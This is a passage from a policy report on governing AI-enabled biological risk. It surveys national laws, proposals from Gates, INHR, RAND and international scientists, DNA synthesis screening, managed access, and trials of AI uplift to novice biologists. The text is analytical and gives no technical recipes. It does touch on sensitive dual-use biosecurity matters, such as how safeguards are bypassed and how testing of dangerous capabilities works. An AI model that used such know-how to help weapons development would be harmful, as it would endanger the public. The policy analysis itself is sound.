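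The law's definitions remain useful. "Organism" includes viruses, and "recombinant DNA" includes molecules made with synthetic segments if they can multiply in a living cell. The law therefore covers an AI-designed gene once someone starts assembling it into such a molecule. As in India and Australia, it does not cover the gene before laboratory work begins. It does not specifically require DNA suppliers to investigate their customers.

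Brazil already has a biosafety regulator (CTNBio), local committees and criminal penalties, which many African countries are still trying to put in place. CTNBio could ask the local committees to consider AI-generated designs when they review a project, without waiting for Brazil's AI bill. This would reach only institutions that work with modified organisms, so it would not affect a software company.

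Peru passed an AI law in 2023, but its stated purpose is to promote AI for economic and social development. Argentina and Mexico belong to the Australia Group and so follow its shared export lists. Brazil is not a member but has its own law on sensitive exports.

### Israel's law on disease agents

Israel's Regulation of Research into Biological Disease Agents Law of 2008 specifically addresses research that terrorists could misuse. It followed a joint study by the country's science academy and its National Security Council on biotechnology in an age of terrorism. Institutions need authorisation from the health ministry to hold or study the disease agents that the law lists. Committees inside institutions review research projects, and a national council advises on the whole system.

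This is closer to dual-use oversight than an ordinary biosafety law is, because reviewers are supposed to consider misuse as well as accidents. But it relies on a list of agents, so it has the same weakness as the lists in China, India and Australia. A scientist who uses AI to alter a listed virus in the laboratory already needs permission to work with that virus, but one who trains a model on published viral genomes may never hold a listed agent, and so may not need permission.

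Israel has not joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so it lacks the treaty duty that other governments could cite to justify requiring DNA screening. It controls exports of biological materials and equipment, using lists based on the Australia Group's. The government's December 2023 AI policy favours flexible guidance from sector regulators over a general law. Under that approach, the health ministry would be the natural regulator for biological design tools because it already runs the system for disease agents.

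### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are funding some of the world's largest AI projects. Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus with American partners, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain, in 2025. Both governments have published AI principles on topics such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, but these are general guidance and do not require models to pass a test for biological risk.

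The clearest biological safeguard in the Gulf comes from G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 and published its own safety framework in February 2025. Under the framework, G42 will set capability thresholds first for biological threats and cyberattacks. If a model crosses a threshold, G42 promises stronger security and tighter limits on deployment. The framework is more specific than anything in the Brazilian bill, but it is voluntary and applies only to G42.

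Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded research centre, signed the same commitments. It publishes many of its Falcon models with open weights, so any test for biological uplift has to come before release.

The UAE's binding rules address problems related to AI-enabled biological risk, but not the risk itself. A 2021 law controls trade in goods and technology that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and it might cover the private sale of a dangerous biological design tool abroad. A 2023 law on the human genome protects people's genetic data but, like China's similar rule, does little about viral genomes.

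Data centres may give Gulf governments more influence than their own models do. A country that hosts computing for foreign companies could require checks on customers who run advanced biological models there. These checks would cost little compared with the buildings and chips, so competition is a more likely reason than money for not having such a rule. A government trying to attract foreign AI companies may not want to be the first to add conditions.

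## What controls have philanthropists and experts proposed?

Philanthropists and independent experts have proposed far more controls than most governments have adopted. They broadly agree that DNA suppliers should check the orders they receive and that somebody should test powerful AI models for biological dangers. They are less specific about who may publish an open-weight model and who should pay for the controls.

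### Bill Gates's plan

On 26 August 2026, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of a foundation that spends heavily on global health, published an essay about AI on his blog. In an abridged version, *Guest essay*, he notes that instructions for making biological weapons were online long before AI became popular. He fears that AI will make it much easier to act on them, even for criminals with very limited skills.

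In a Reuters interview that week, republished by The Indian Express, he proposed more specifically that countries monitor AI's ability to create molecules and carry out biological attacks. He said this would not hold back any technology company. That is probably true of monitoring alone, since a regulator can test a model without stopping its sale. But drug companies want AI because it can create molecules, so any restriction that followed from the monitoring would take away some of that benefit. Anthropic already accepts some of this loss. In August it announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. But according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model.

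Monitoring also needs a rule about what happens when a model does badly. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, to develop and run national security tests for AI. Gates called the choice of body "a silly conversation" and said the United States must first establish which criteria would lead to which action. The criteria are harder to settle than the choice of body, but Reuters did not report Gates proposing any for biology.

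Gates's largest proposal, in *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), is a new international organisation that would combine elements of nuclear weapons inspection, international aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. These three systems would do quite different things for biology.

Nuclear inspectors visit declared sites and check that no material is missing. That works because weapons-grade material is scarce and measurable, whereas anyone with access to an AI model's weights can copy them and nothing will be missing. Inspectors could visit the few data centres able to train the largest general-purpose models, but they would miss a biological design tool that a university trained on eight graphics processors.

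Aviation regulation is a better model for regulating DNA suppliers. Countries agree on common safety standards and write them into national law, and a United Nations agency audits the national regulators. A similar system for synthesis screening would let a buyer in one country rely on a regulator in another. The 1987 ozone treaty also gives countries an incentive to join by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. Its members later set up a fund to help poorer countries meet their obligations, and countries that cannot afford inspectors for synthesis screening would need similar help.

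Gates acknowledges that governments move slowly and that the plan needs some cooperation between the United States and China. He expects the work to take years. Yet he told Axios that risks in biology and several other areas were "flashing either yellow or red", so he must want other controls in the meantime. GeekWire reports that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide but doesn't expect one.

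Gates hoped to put his ideas to Xi Jinping in person, and his staff were trying to arrange a meeting, tentatively for November 2026. He told Reuters that China might restrict dangerous model releases if the United States did so first. The two men had last met in Beijing in June 2023, just after Gates's foundation pledged $50 million to help China fight disease, according to Space War's *Xi Jinping meets with 'old friend' Bill Gates in Beijing* (2023). A search of English-language news from 1 November 2026 onwards found no report of the new meeting taking place, but it could have missed a meeting that only Chinese outlets covered.

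### INHR's twenty recommendations

Gates wrote for the general public, while INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) is a more practical list for officials. INHR, a Geneva non-profit with an American parent organisation, jointly runs talks on military AI with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The participants include retired generals and diplomats from China, Russia, India and several Western countries. A working group on AI and biology began in May 2024 as part of the talks, and INHR published the results in December 2025.

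Thirteen other organisations endorsed the list. They include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United Services Institution of India, St Petersburg State University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and a trade and development centre based in Guinea and Switzerland. No government endorsed it, and INHR says the list may not reflect the views of everyone who took part.

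The recommendations cover general-purpose models and biological design tools, but only for harm on a global scale. The first three are about skills:

1. Train people in government, companies and universities to deal with AI-enabled biological risk.
2. Work with AI developers and biosecurity experts to keep improving risk assessments and tests.
3. Encourage investors to provide AI start-ups with training in biosecurity and safeguards as a condition of funding.

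The next eight deal with testing and industry practice:

4. Involve companies in writing codes of conduct and rules, including tests before release and thresholds based on what a model can do. For biological models, consider a risk assessment before development starts.
5. Concentrate first on abilities that could lead to global harm.
6. Require regular tests for those abilities, and decide what should happen when a model has them.
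7. Build or oversee government teams that probe models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and teams that fix the weaknesses (blue-teaming).
8. Share standard tests for whole systems of models, robots and tools.
9. Reward companies and academic laboratories for developing safeguards.
10. Weigh the benefits and risks of different ways to release a model, and consider when to limit access to its weights, code or training data.
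11. Consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily.

Another five concern national government:

12. Write a national policy on severe AI-enabled biological risk.
13. Choose one agency as the technical contact between national security, disease control and AI security bodies.
14. Assess the level of risk with developers, intelligence agencies and health officials, and design policy to match.
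15. Treat different risks separately, for example accidents and misuse, or general-purpose and biological models.
16. Adopt screening rules for DNA suppliers, their customers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers.

The last four concern other countries:

17. Strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, for example by giving its members scientific advice on AI.
18. Discuss possible international agreements or institutions.
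19. Name one agency as the technical contact for other governments.
20. Share information about threats across borders.

The list calls on governments to require tests and establish screening policies, but only to consider when regulation of open-weight models might be appropriate. A stricter line on these models could have lost INHR support in China, where officials celebrate open models, though the text does not explain the difference. The list also sets no deadlines or test thresholds, so a government could claim to have followed much of it without restricting anything.

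Some of the most modest proposals would be the easiest to carry out. A single contact point (13 and 19) needs only a few officials, and in China it could link the chatbot regulator with the biosecurity agencies. Having investors insist on biosecurity training (3) would suit the Gulf, where the state finances much of the AI industry. Private investors competing for a promising start-up have less reason to insist on it.

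Chinese and American experts have gone further on mirror life, which does not yet exist and would consist of organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. In a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, NTI (2026) agreed that nobody should ever create such organisms and called for national and international frameworks against them. Because no company or laboratory depends on mirror life, a total ban on it is easier to accept than one on AI models or synthetic DNA.

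### The scientists' statement from London

The statement that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed in London in April 2026 is more urgent. It describes present safeguards on AI models as "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly for open-weight models. The statement came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, also took part. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published the statement in full.

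The scientists want developers to restrict the most dangerous biological abilities and datasets to validated users until society has better defences. For closed models, this means identity checks, monitoring, and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. For open-weight models, they recommend removing hazardous biological knowledge from the training data. Like Chan and colleagues, they do not consider such filtering sufficient, but they think it may allow time to develop stronger safeguards.

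The scientists also ask the leading AI countries to learn to measure uplift for both experts and novices. Authorities would get early access to models that might provide a lot of uplift, under a tiered system like laboratory biosafety levels. The scientists call comprehensive, mandatory synthesis screening an "immediate priority" and want governments to coordinate it internationally.

The statement is stricter about cyberattacks than about biology. On cyberattacks, it asks governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. The biology section does not call for delayed release, apparently because the scientists expect biological dangers to develop more slowly. But they also argue that governments should prepare before dangerous abilities emerge. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release,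 so the case for being able to delay one is at least as strong in biology.

Most countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia do not develop leading AI models, so much of the statement does not apply to them. The main exception is its final recommendation, that governments invest in detecting and containing biological attacks, especially in regions where weak defences endanger everyone.

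### Who would act, and whom would each control stop?

The proposals rely on a few controls that apply in different places. INHR and the London scientists do not estimate what theirs would cost, so the table lists types of cost instead of amounts.

| Control | Who acts | Main costs | Whom it could stop | Could a country without AI laboratories or DNA makers use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory synthesis screening | DNA suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesisers | Expert review of flagged orders, record storage, audits | People who have to buy DNA | Yes, by telling laboratories which suppliers to use |
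| Managed access | Tool developers and data repositories | Vetting staff, delays for honest scientists | People without a credible employer or purpose | Partly, by vouching for its own scientists |
| Testing before release | Developers and public institutes | Scarce specialists, computing | Nobody directly, but results can trigger restrictions | Partly, by using other countries' results |
| Detection of misuse | Companies, police, intelligence and health agencies | Shared data systems, loss of privacy | Groups that leave traces in several places | Yes, if others share information |
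| Deterrence through preparedness | Health and security ministries | Laboratories, disease surveillance, medicines | Attackers who expect to fail or be caught | Yes |

### Mandatory synthesis screening

The broadest recent appeal for mandatory screening is an American open letter of 3 June 2026, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Its signatories ask Congress to require screening by DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines. Suppliers would also keep records of orders in case screening missed a threat. The signatories argue that people are less likely to misuse DNA if they know someone can trace it to them.

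NSCEB (2026), the American national security commission on biotechnology, counted 69 AI and national security leaders among the signatories of a letter supporting mandatory screening of DNA synthesis. The signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The DNA makers' support is more telling because the rule would apply to them and not to the AI companies, although a large supplier that already screens would benefit from a law that imposed the same costs on cheaper rivals.

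The letter says AI now outperforms virologists with doctorates on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but calls the evidence on what this means for present threats "genuinely mixed". It adds that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. A government that ranks AI-assisted terrorism low, as most in Southeast Asia appear to, could therefore still accept the case for screening.

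Any law would also need enforcement. A signatory writing in The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that a rule without audits or consequences is voluntary in practice. Audits would add to the cost, and a small regulator might have no one who can assess a supplier's software. Fixed lists of dangerous sequences are another weakness, though *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that easy design of new organisms is still well beyond the most advanced AI.

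Screening could also consider where a design came from. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends checking metadata and audit logs before a supplier makes DNA. These records could show which tool produced a design and how, which might help a supplier judge a sequence that resembles nothing on its list of dangerous sequences. Developers and suppliers would first have to agree on a common format, and honest customers would have to reveal more about unpublished work.

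The open letter asks for a law only in the United States. INHR's version also covers customers, so it could apply in a country such as Zambia, which might have no supplier to regulate. The Zambian government could require every licensed laboratory to buy from suppliers that screen, and check invoices during ordinary inspections. This would cost the government little, although laboratories might pay more or wait longer for their DNA. It would not affect buyers unknown to the government.

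Christine Wormuth, the president of NTI and another signatory, wants Congress to set a standard that the United States can promote abroad. She wants governments to use other safeguards alongside screening, and names managed access as one.

### Managed access to design tools and data

Under managed access, a scientist applies with proof of identity, employer and purpose. The provider then lets her use the tool on its own server, without giving her a copy. The provider records what she does and can end her access if something looks wrong.

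Drug and biotechnology companies already restrict much of their data for commercial reasons. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's August 2026 report on AI and biosecurity, told Axios that she is more concerned about open tools and data, including from universities. She does not want to close biology in general, and suggests large public projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can use the most easily misused datasets.

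Providers can also filter what goes into a biological design tool and what comes out. One measure in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* is to do this with a classifier, which is separate software that could block a design that looks dangerous. Like the identity check, the filter is reliable only while the provider controls the tool.

Managed access would work best against someone working alone without a laboratory or employer. A well-funded group could train its own tool, and a state could order one of its institutes to do so.

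Managed access could be unfair to scientists in poorer countries. A provider in Boston will recognise a famous university more readily than a public health laboratory in Lagos, and the London scientists' phrase "vetted institutions" does not specify who would vet them. A national contact point of the kind INHR recommends could confirm that a laboratory and its staff are genuine. Africa CDC's certification scheme could also do this, though many computational biologists will never work in a certified laboratory. Without such an arrangement, managed access might keep honest scientists in these countries from tools they could use against local diseases.

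### Biological testing before release

Testing usually starts with specialists who try to get dangerous help from a model. A stronger test directly measures how much the model helps people by comparing its users with a group that has only the internet. Testers can use a harmless organism that requires similar skills, so that nobody has to make a dangerous one. INHR warns government teams against confirming a risk in the laboratory if that could create a real hazard.

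INHR wants standard tests that cover the chatbot together with the design tools and robots it works with, since testing only the chatbot could miss dangers that appear when they are combined. These tests cost more and go out of date faster, because a new tool can change the result even if the model stays the same.

Developers have the best access to their own models before release. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* says they usually learn of serious risks long before governments do, and argues that they should therefore help shape the rules from the start. It cites a 2026 safety report that found several leading developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But developers also lose money when a test delays a product,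 which is a good reason for the London scientists' demand that they not make the most consequential judgements alone.

A country without AI laboratories could still test some models. If it has enough computing power and a few biologists, it can download an open-weight model and test it without permission. It would learn of the danger only after the release, but it could still restrict companies that host the model locally. To test a closed model before release, it would need an invitation from the developer. Most small countries would do better to use the results of an established AI safety institute and spend their money elsewhere.

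### RAND's nine mitigations

RAND's report, published on 18 August 2026, combines nine mitigations on the assumption that attackers can get past any single one. Its researchers planned for an event at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic. Guerra said on RAND's podcast that disasters on this scale have already occurred naturally. She compared about 7 million confirmed COVID-19 deaths with an estimated 50 million to 100 million from the 1918 influenza pandemic.

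The researchers looked at what different attackers can do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and how each mitigation would slow them down. Together, the nine mitigations are meant to limit access to dangerous information, make materials harder to get, detect misuse early and deter people from trying.

Which of these controls helps most depends on the attacker. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, limits on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources. States and other well-equipped groups may be able to get around those limits, so governments would have to persuade them that an attack would bring them too much harm or too little gain. RAND therefore counts public health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attack would achieve less against a country that can identify an outbreak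 within days and treat people quickly. This is more likely to deter a state that weighs risks and benefits than a cult that wants destruction for its own sake.

Detection would cover part of the gap between access limits and deterrence. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller may each notice something slightly odd about the same customer but lack enough evidence to act. Someone who saw all three reports could recognise a pattern. RAND concludes that recognising such patterns requires a central system for sharing information, which no single organisation can provide.

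Such a system would be difficult to run across borders. A Chinese supplier may not be allowed to send customer records abroad, and an American one may not want a foreign government to read them. Harmless coincidences could also put honest scientists under suspicion. A regional system might be easier to start. Southeast Asia could build on its network of defence experts, although that network doesn't include the DNA suppliers and hospitals that would notice a problem first.

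RAND expects its strategy to require new research, changes to institutions, clearer laws and international coordination. It advises governments to invest before the danger is undeniable. Preparedness is the easiest part of the strategy to justify for a country with no AI industry, because it also helps against natural outbreaks.

### Who pays, and who sets the priorities?

Philanthropists pay for some of the meetings at which experts from rival countries agree on these proposals. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate part of their wealth, funded the INHR talks on military AI that produced the recommendations. The working group on biology met in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai, and online. Private funding can make such meetings possible when governments distrust each other too much to organise them. The resulting proposals are not binding, but Chinese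 and Indian officials can read a proposal that their own experts helped to write.

Sentinel Bio, an American fund that makes biosecurity grants, endorsed INHR's list. So did the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss non-profit that gives DNA suppliers free screening software. Small suppliers can use this software even if their governments never pass a law on screening.

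The Gates Foundation works mainly on health. Besides its 2023 pledge to China, it is working with Anthropic on AI-powered health checks in pregnancy and with OpenAI on tools for health workers in Rwanda, according to The Indian Express. The foundation aims to spend $200 billion by 2045, with a growing focus on AI. These projects do not restrict dangerous models or DNA orders, but spending on disease control can strengthen the laboratories and surveillance that RAND's idea of deterrence depends on.

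Countries that rely on foreign donors risk letting them choose which problems to work on. INHR limits its recommendations to harm on a global scale, and RAND plans for something far worse than COVID-19, but health officials in Africa and Southeast Asia tend to start with natural outbreaks, then laboratory accidents. If a grant pays for a specialist in AI-designed pathogens at a ministry that cannot afford enough ordinary laboratory inspectors, the country may end up better prepared for the donor's worst case than for the emergency it is most likely to face.

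INHR's text offers a partial reply. It explains that its scope is narrow because identifying and reducing every type of AI-enabled biological risk at once is too hard. It also discloses its funders, and its endorsers come from several countries whose governments are often at odds with the United States. However, only one of the 14 organisations has a base in Africa, and none is listed as based in Latin America, the Middle East or Southeast Asia outside Singapore. The list is therefore better evidence of agreement between the large powers than of what poorer countries want.

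Gates argues in *Guest essay* that AI companies should not lead on solutions, partly because "in a democratic society it's not their role to decide these things". The same objection applies to a billionaire who takes a plan to a head of state, particularly Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and whose foundation works with two of the companies that his plan would monitor. He says elected officials, health workers and community leaders should develop the solutions in public. A foundation could support that by paying for a health ministry's own assessment of its biological risks before offering it money for a particular control.

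## Why do some governments adopt these controls while others decline?

Most governments outside the United States and Europe regulate dangerous pathogens by law but rely on guidance for AI. Few, if any, require DNA suppliers to screen the orders they receive.

| Country | AI rule | Pathogen or biological weapons rule | DNA screening rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding: 2023 measures on public AI services, which do not name biological weapons. Voluntary: AI Safety Governance Framework, which does | Binding: Biosecurity Law | None found; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
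| India | Voluntary: 2025 AI guidelines | Binding: 1989 rules on microorganisms; 2005 weapons act | None found |
| Singapore | Voluntary: Model AI Governance Framework | Binding: Biological Agents and Toxins Act | Not in the main laws |
| Philippines | Voluntary: ASEAN guide | Binding: ban on biological weapons for terrorist purposes. No force yet: weapons convention bill | Not in the main laws |
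| South Korea | Binding, with light enforcement: AI Basic Act | Binding: laws on pathogens and modified organisms | None found |
| Japan | Binding, without penalties: AI Promotion Act | Binding: Infectious Diseases Control Law | None found |
| Australia | Policy only: National AI Plan | Binding: Gene Technology Act; scheme for security-sensitive agents | Not in the main laws |
| New Zealand | Policy only: 2025 AI strategy | Binding: 1996 act on new organisms | Reportedly under consideration |
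| Canada | Voluntary: 2023 code for generative AI | Binding: Human Pathogens and Toxins Act | Not in the main law |
| Nigeria | Non-binding: Bletchley Declaration | Binding: biosafety acts of 2015 and 2019 | Not in the main laws |
| Brazil | No force yet: AI bill | Binding: Biosafety Law | Not in the main law |
| Israel | Voluntary: 2023 AI policy | Binding: 2008 law on disease agents | Not established |
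| United Arab Emirates | Voluntary: AI principles | Binding: 2021 law on trade in weapons-related goods | Not established |

"None found" means a search found no rule. "Not in the main laws" means the laws in that row contain no express duty to screen, though a ministry may have imposed one elsewhere.

A good explanation has to fit all three columns. A simple dislike of regulation doesn't fit, because ministers passed such strict pathogen laws. Fear of bioterrorism probably wasn't their main motive either, because they still don't check DNA orders.

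### Doubt that AI adds much risk

Sceptics argue that making a pathogen takes practical skill that instructions can't supply. Instructions have been available for decades, yet Aum Shinrikyo failed to make a working biological weapon even with money and trained scientists. A chatbot can explain a procedure, but someone still has to carry it out. On this view, a government that restricts AI before anyone has shown that it helps people do real laboratory work is acting on a guess. India's AI committee came close to this position when it asked for "empirical evidence of harm".

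*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial, is the sceptics' best evidence. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

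Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). That difference is far too small to show that AI lowered success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

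After the trial, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely. There were other signs of modest help. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the others reached the step.

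*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift when novices worked only on a computer. Its 57 participants tried eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper reports this gain as an odds ratio of 4.16, so "four times as accurate" slightly overstates it. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, scored 22%.

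The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where the group without AI did slightly better. Both groups had the scientific paper that explained the method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the need for AI. The result is less reliable because of a mistake in the instructions, but it suggests that AI helps novices partly by finding the right document.

### Why the two studies differ

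A computer task ends when someone submits an answer, and a model can often supply one. In a laboratory, a person also has to carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and fix it. An error that would lose a few marks on a test can waste a week of laboratory work. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial said YouTube helped them most, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

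People were also poor at getting help from AI. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to the model, and the heaviest users did no better than the others at growing cells. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University finds it paradoxical that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

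Bad advice may have mattered more than poor laboratory technique. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It examined choosing which pieces of DNA to join, a step that needs no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 29 of them then used the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

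The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Still, the finding weakens the sceptics' argument, because developers can correct a model's bad advice more easily than a novice can acquire years of experience. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

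Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience for protection. SecureBio staff also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study. Much of the recent evidence against the sceptics therefore comes from one organisation. It may still be right, but independent trials are more valuable as a result.

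### What nobody knows about the newest models

Neither study tested the models of late 2026. Active Site, the non-profit behind the laboratory trial, planned to publish a follow-up this year, according to Hindustan Times, but a search found no results from that follow-up. Rodriguez and colleagues give a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but they studied old transcripts rather than new participants in a laboratory.

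The effect on experts is even less certain. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Hindustan Times that people with an advanced biology degree might gain more from AI than novices. Anthropic found that its models helped such people work faster and write better plans for complex virology experiments, but every plan contained an error that would have made it fail. No published experiment has shown whether AI can help someone make a virus that causes disease, or keep production going long enough to make a weapon. Such an experiment could violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

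Trials also take longer than the time between model releases. An organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, says that four new leading models came out during it. The organiser proposes a trial every six months, with quicker tests in between. This would work for a model on a company's servers, because the company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a danger. The organiser acknowledges that the proposal fails for releases that cannot be reversed, which include open-weight models.

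Even so, the first trial changed some minds. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the true figure. The virologists were the least accurate. The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they saw the trial's results.

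Even a 0.2% chance of $1 trillion in damage in a single year would justify some spending, because the expected loss is $2 billion. That figure covers the whole world and includes laboratory accidents, so AI accounts for only part of it, but synthesis screening would also reduce risks unrelated to AI.

Doubt about AI is therefore a reasonable argument against expensive rules on models, at least until there are better trials. It doesn't explain the last column of the table, because the case for screening DNA orders predates chatbots. It also doesn't explain why China acknowledges the danger in its guidance but requires no biological test before a model is released.

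### Do states ignore weapons that work badly?

In *Voluntary Weapons Control* (2026), Dirk van der Kley, who leads a team on genetics and geopolitics at the Australian National University, argues that states have little interest in seriously regulating the technologies behind biological weapons because the weapons have been so ineffective in battle. They have mostly failed, he says, because they are hard to deliver in the field. He adds that a newly designed agent would need extensive testing and that someone working alone would most likely produce a dud.

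The Biological Weapons Convention has focused on state-run weapons facilities, but most of the relevant skill and equipment is now in companies and universities. DNA suppliers have been left to decide for themselves how carefully to check orders. Competition keeps their prices low, so paying an expert to review a small order may cost more than the order is worth. Suppliers also lack the customer information that governments hold, and they have a financial interest in accepting orders. Van der Kley calls this unsustainable. He wants governments to run a platform that verifies new customers and to keep a shared record of orders so that police can see patterns across suppliers.

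Van der Kley is right about who is in charge of DNA orders, but his explanation is weaker, because a weapon can be useless to an army and still be very dangerous. A general wants a weapon that hits a chosen target and spares his own troops, while a cult may not care about either. Van der Kley makes part of this argument himself when he notes that a living agent, unlike any other weapon, can copy itself, evolve and spread around the world.

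Low military value should also make these technologies easier to regulate, because a government gives up little by restricting a weapon it doesn't want. The table supports this argument. Singapore passed its law after a laboratory infection and the American anthrax letters, neither of which was related to warfare. Japan and Canada also have strict controls on pathogens. These laws would be hard to explain if military usefulness decided what governments regulate.

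Governments may have neglected DNA orders simply because in most countries no agency was responsible for companies that sell DNA by post. A law on pathogens, by contrast, gave more work to health ministries, whose inspectors already visited laboratories.

### Growth and the technology race

Governments that regulate AI lightly cite economic growth more openly than any other reason. India's principle of "Innovation over Restraint" and Japan's aim to be the easiest country for AI developers to work in are typical examples.

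Governments that decline these controls have a stronger case than critics sometimes allow. Economic growth pays for hospitals, and the design tools that worry security experts may also help produce new vaccines. A country that restricts its developers may drive them abroad. It would then lose jobs and face the same danger, because anyone could still download a foreign model.

This explains the AI column well. Even South Korea, which is just as keen to compete, softened its binding law with a grace period.

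Concern for economic growth does not explain governments' choices about DNA synthesis screening well. The world market for DNA synthesis is worth just over $1 billion a year, according to a Tianjin University estimate, so a government could pay for screening across its DNA industry without visibly affecting growth.

Governments don't consistently treat the burden on biotechnology as a reason to decline controls. Nigeria can imprison people for unapproved genetic work, and China bars individuals from running pathogen laboratories. Both governments adopted these rules even though they burden biotechnology.

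### Too few inspectors and too much disease

Officials in poorer countries can reasonably argue that an unenforced law is worse than no law, because it falsely reassures foreign partners and takes staff away from laws that do work. India's AI committee gave limited regulatory capacity as one reason for starting with voluntary measures.

A shortage of skilled staff is a strong argument against AI testing in a country with only a handful of trained virologists, who have more useful work to do. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which many health ministries could raise if they had to, but it also needed four people working on little else for more than a year. According to METR's post, skilled staff are harder to find than money.

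Lack of capacity is a less convincing explanation for which laws exist. Japan, Singapore and Australia have experienced regulators but no clear duty to screen DNA orders. Nigeria has fewer resources, but its 2019 act has some of the broadest wording in the table and could cover redesigning a virus on a laptop. Capacity seems to affect whether officials enforce a law more than whether parliament passes it. Capacity also matters less for a rule that only specifies where licensed laboratories can buy their DNA.

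Health ministers have another good reason to give AI lower priority. Natural disease kills people every year, while no one has yet died in a known AI-assisted biological attack. Van der Kley points to H5N1 bird flu, which has spread among birds and increasingly mammals for five years while scientists watch for a wider outbreak in people. A minister who moved money from bird flu to AI testing would struggle to defend that decision if the virus began to spread between humans.

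That argument is about how to divide a budget, and it is strongest against expensive controls. It is weaker against a rule on DNA purchases, which would take almost no money from a vaccination programme.

### Should foreign developers carry the burden?

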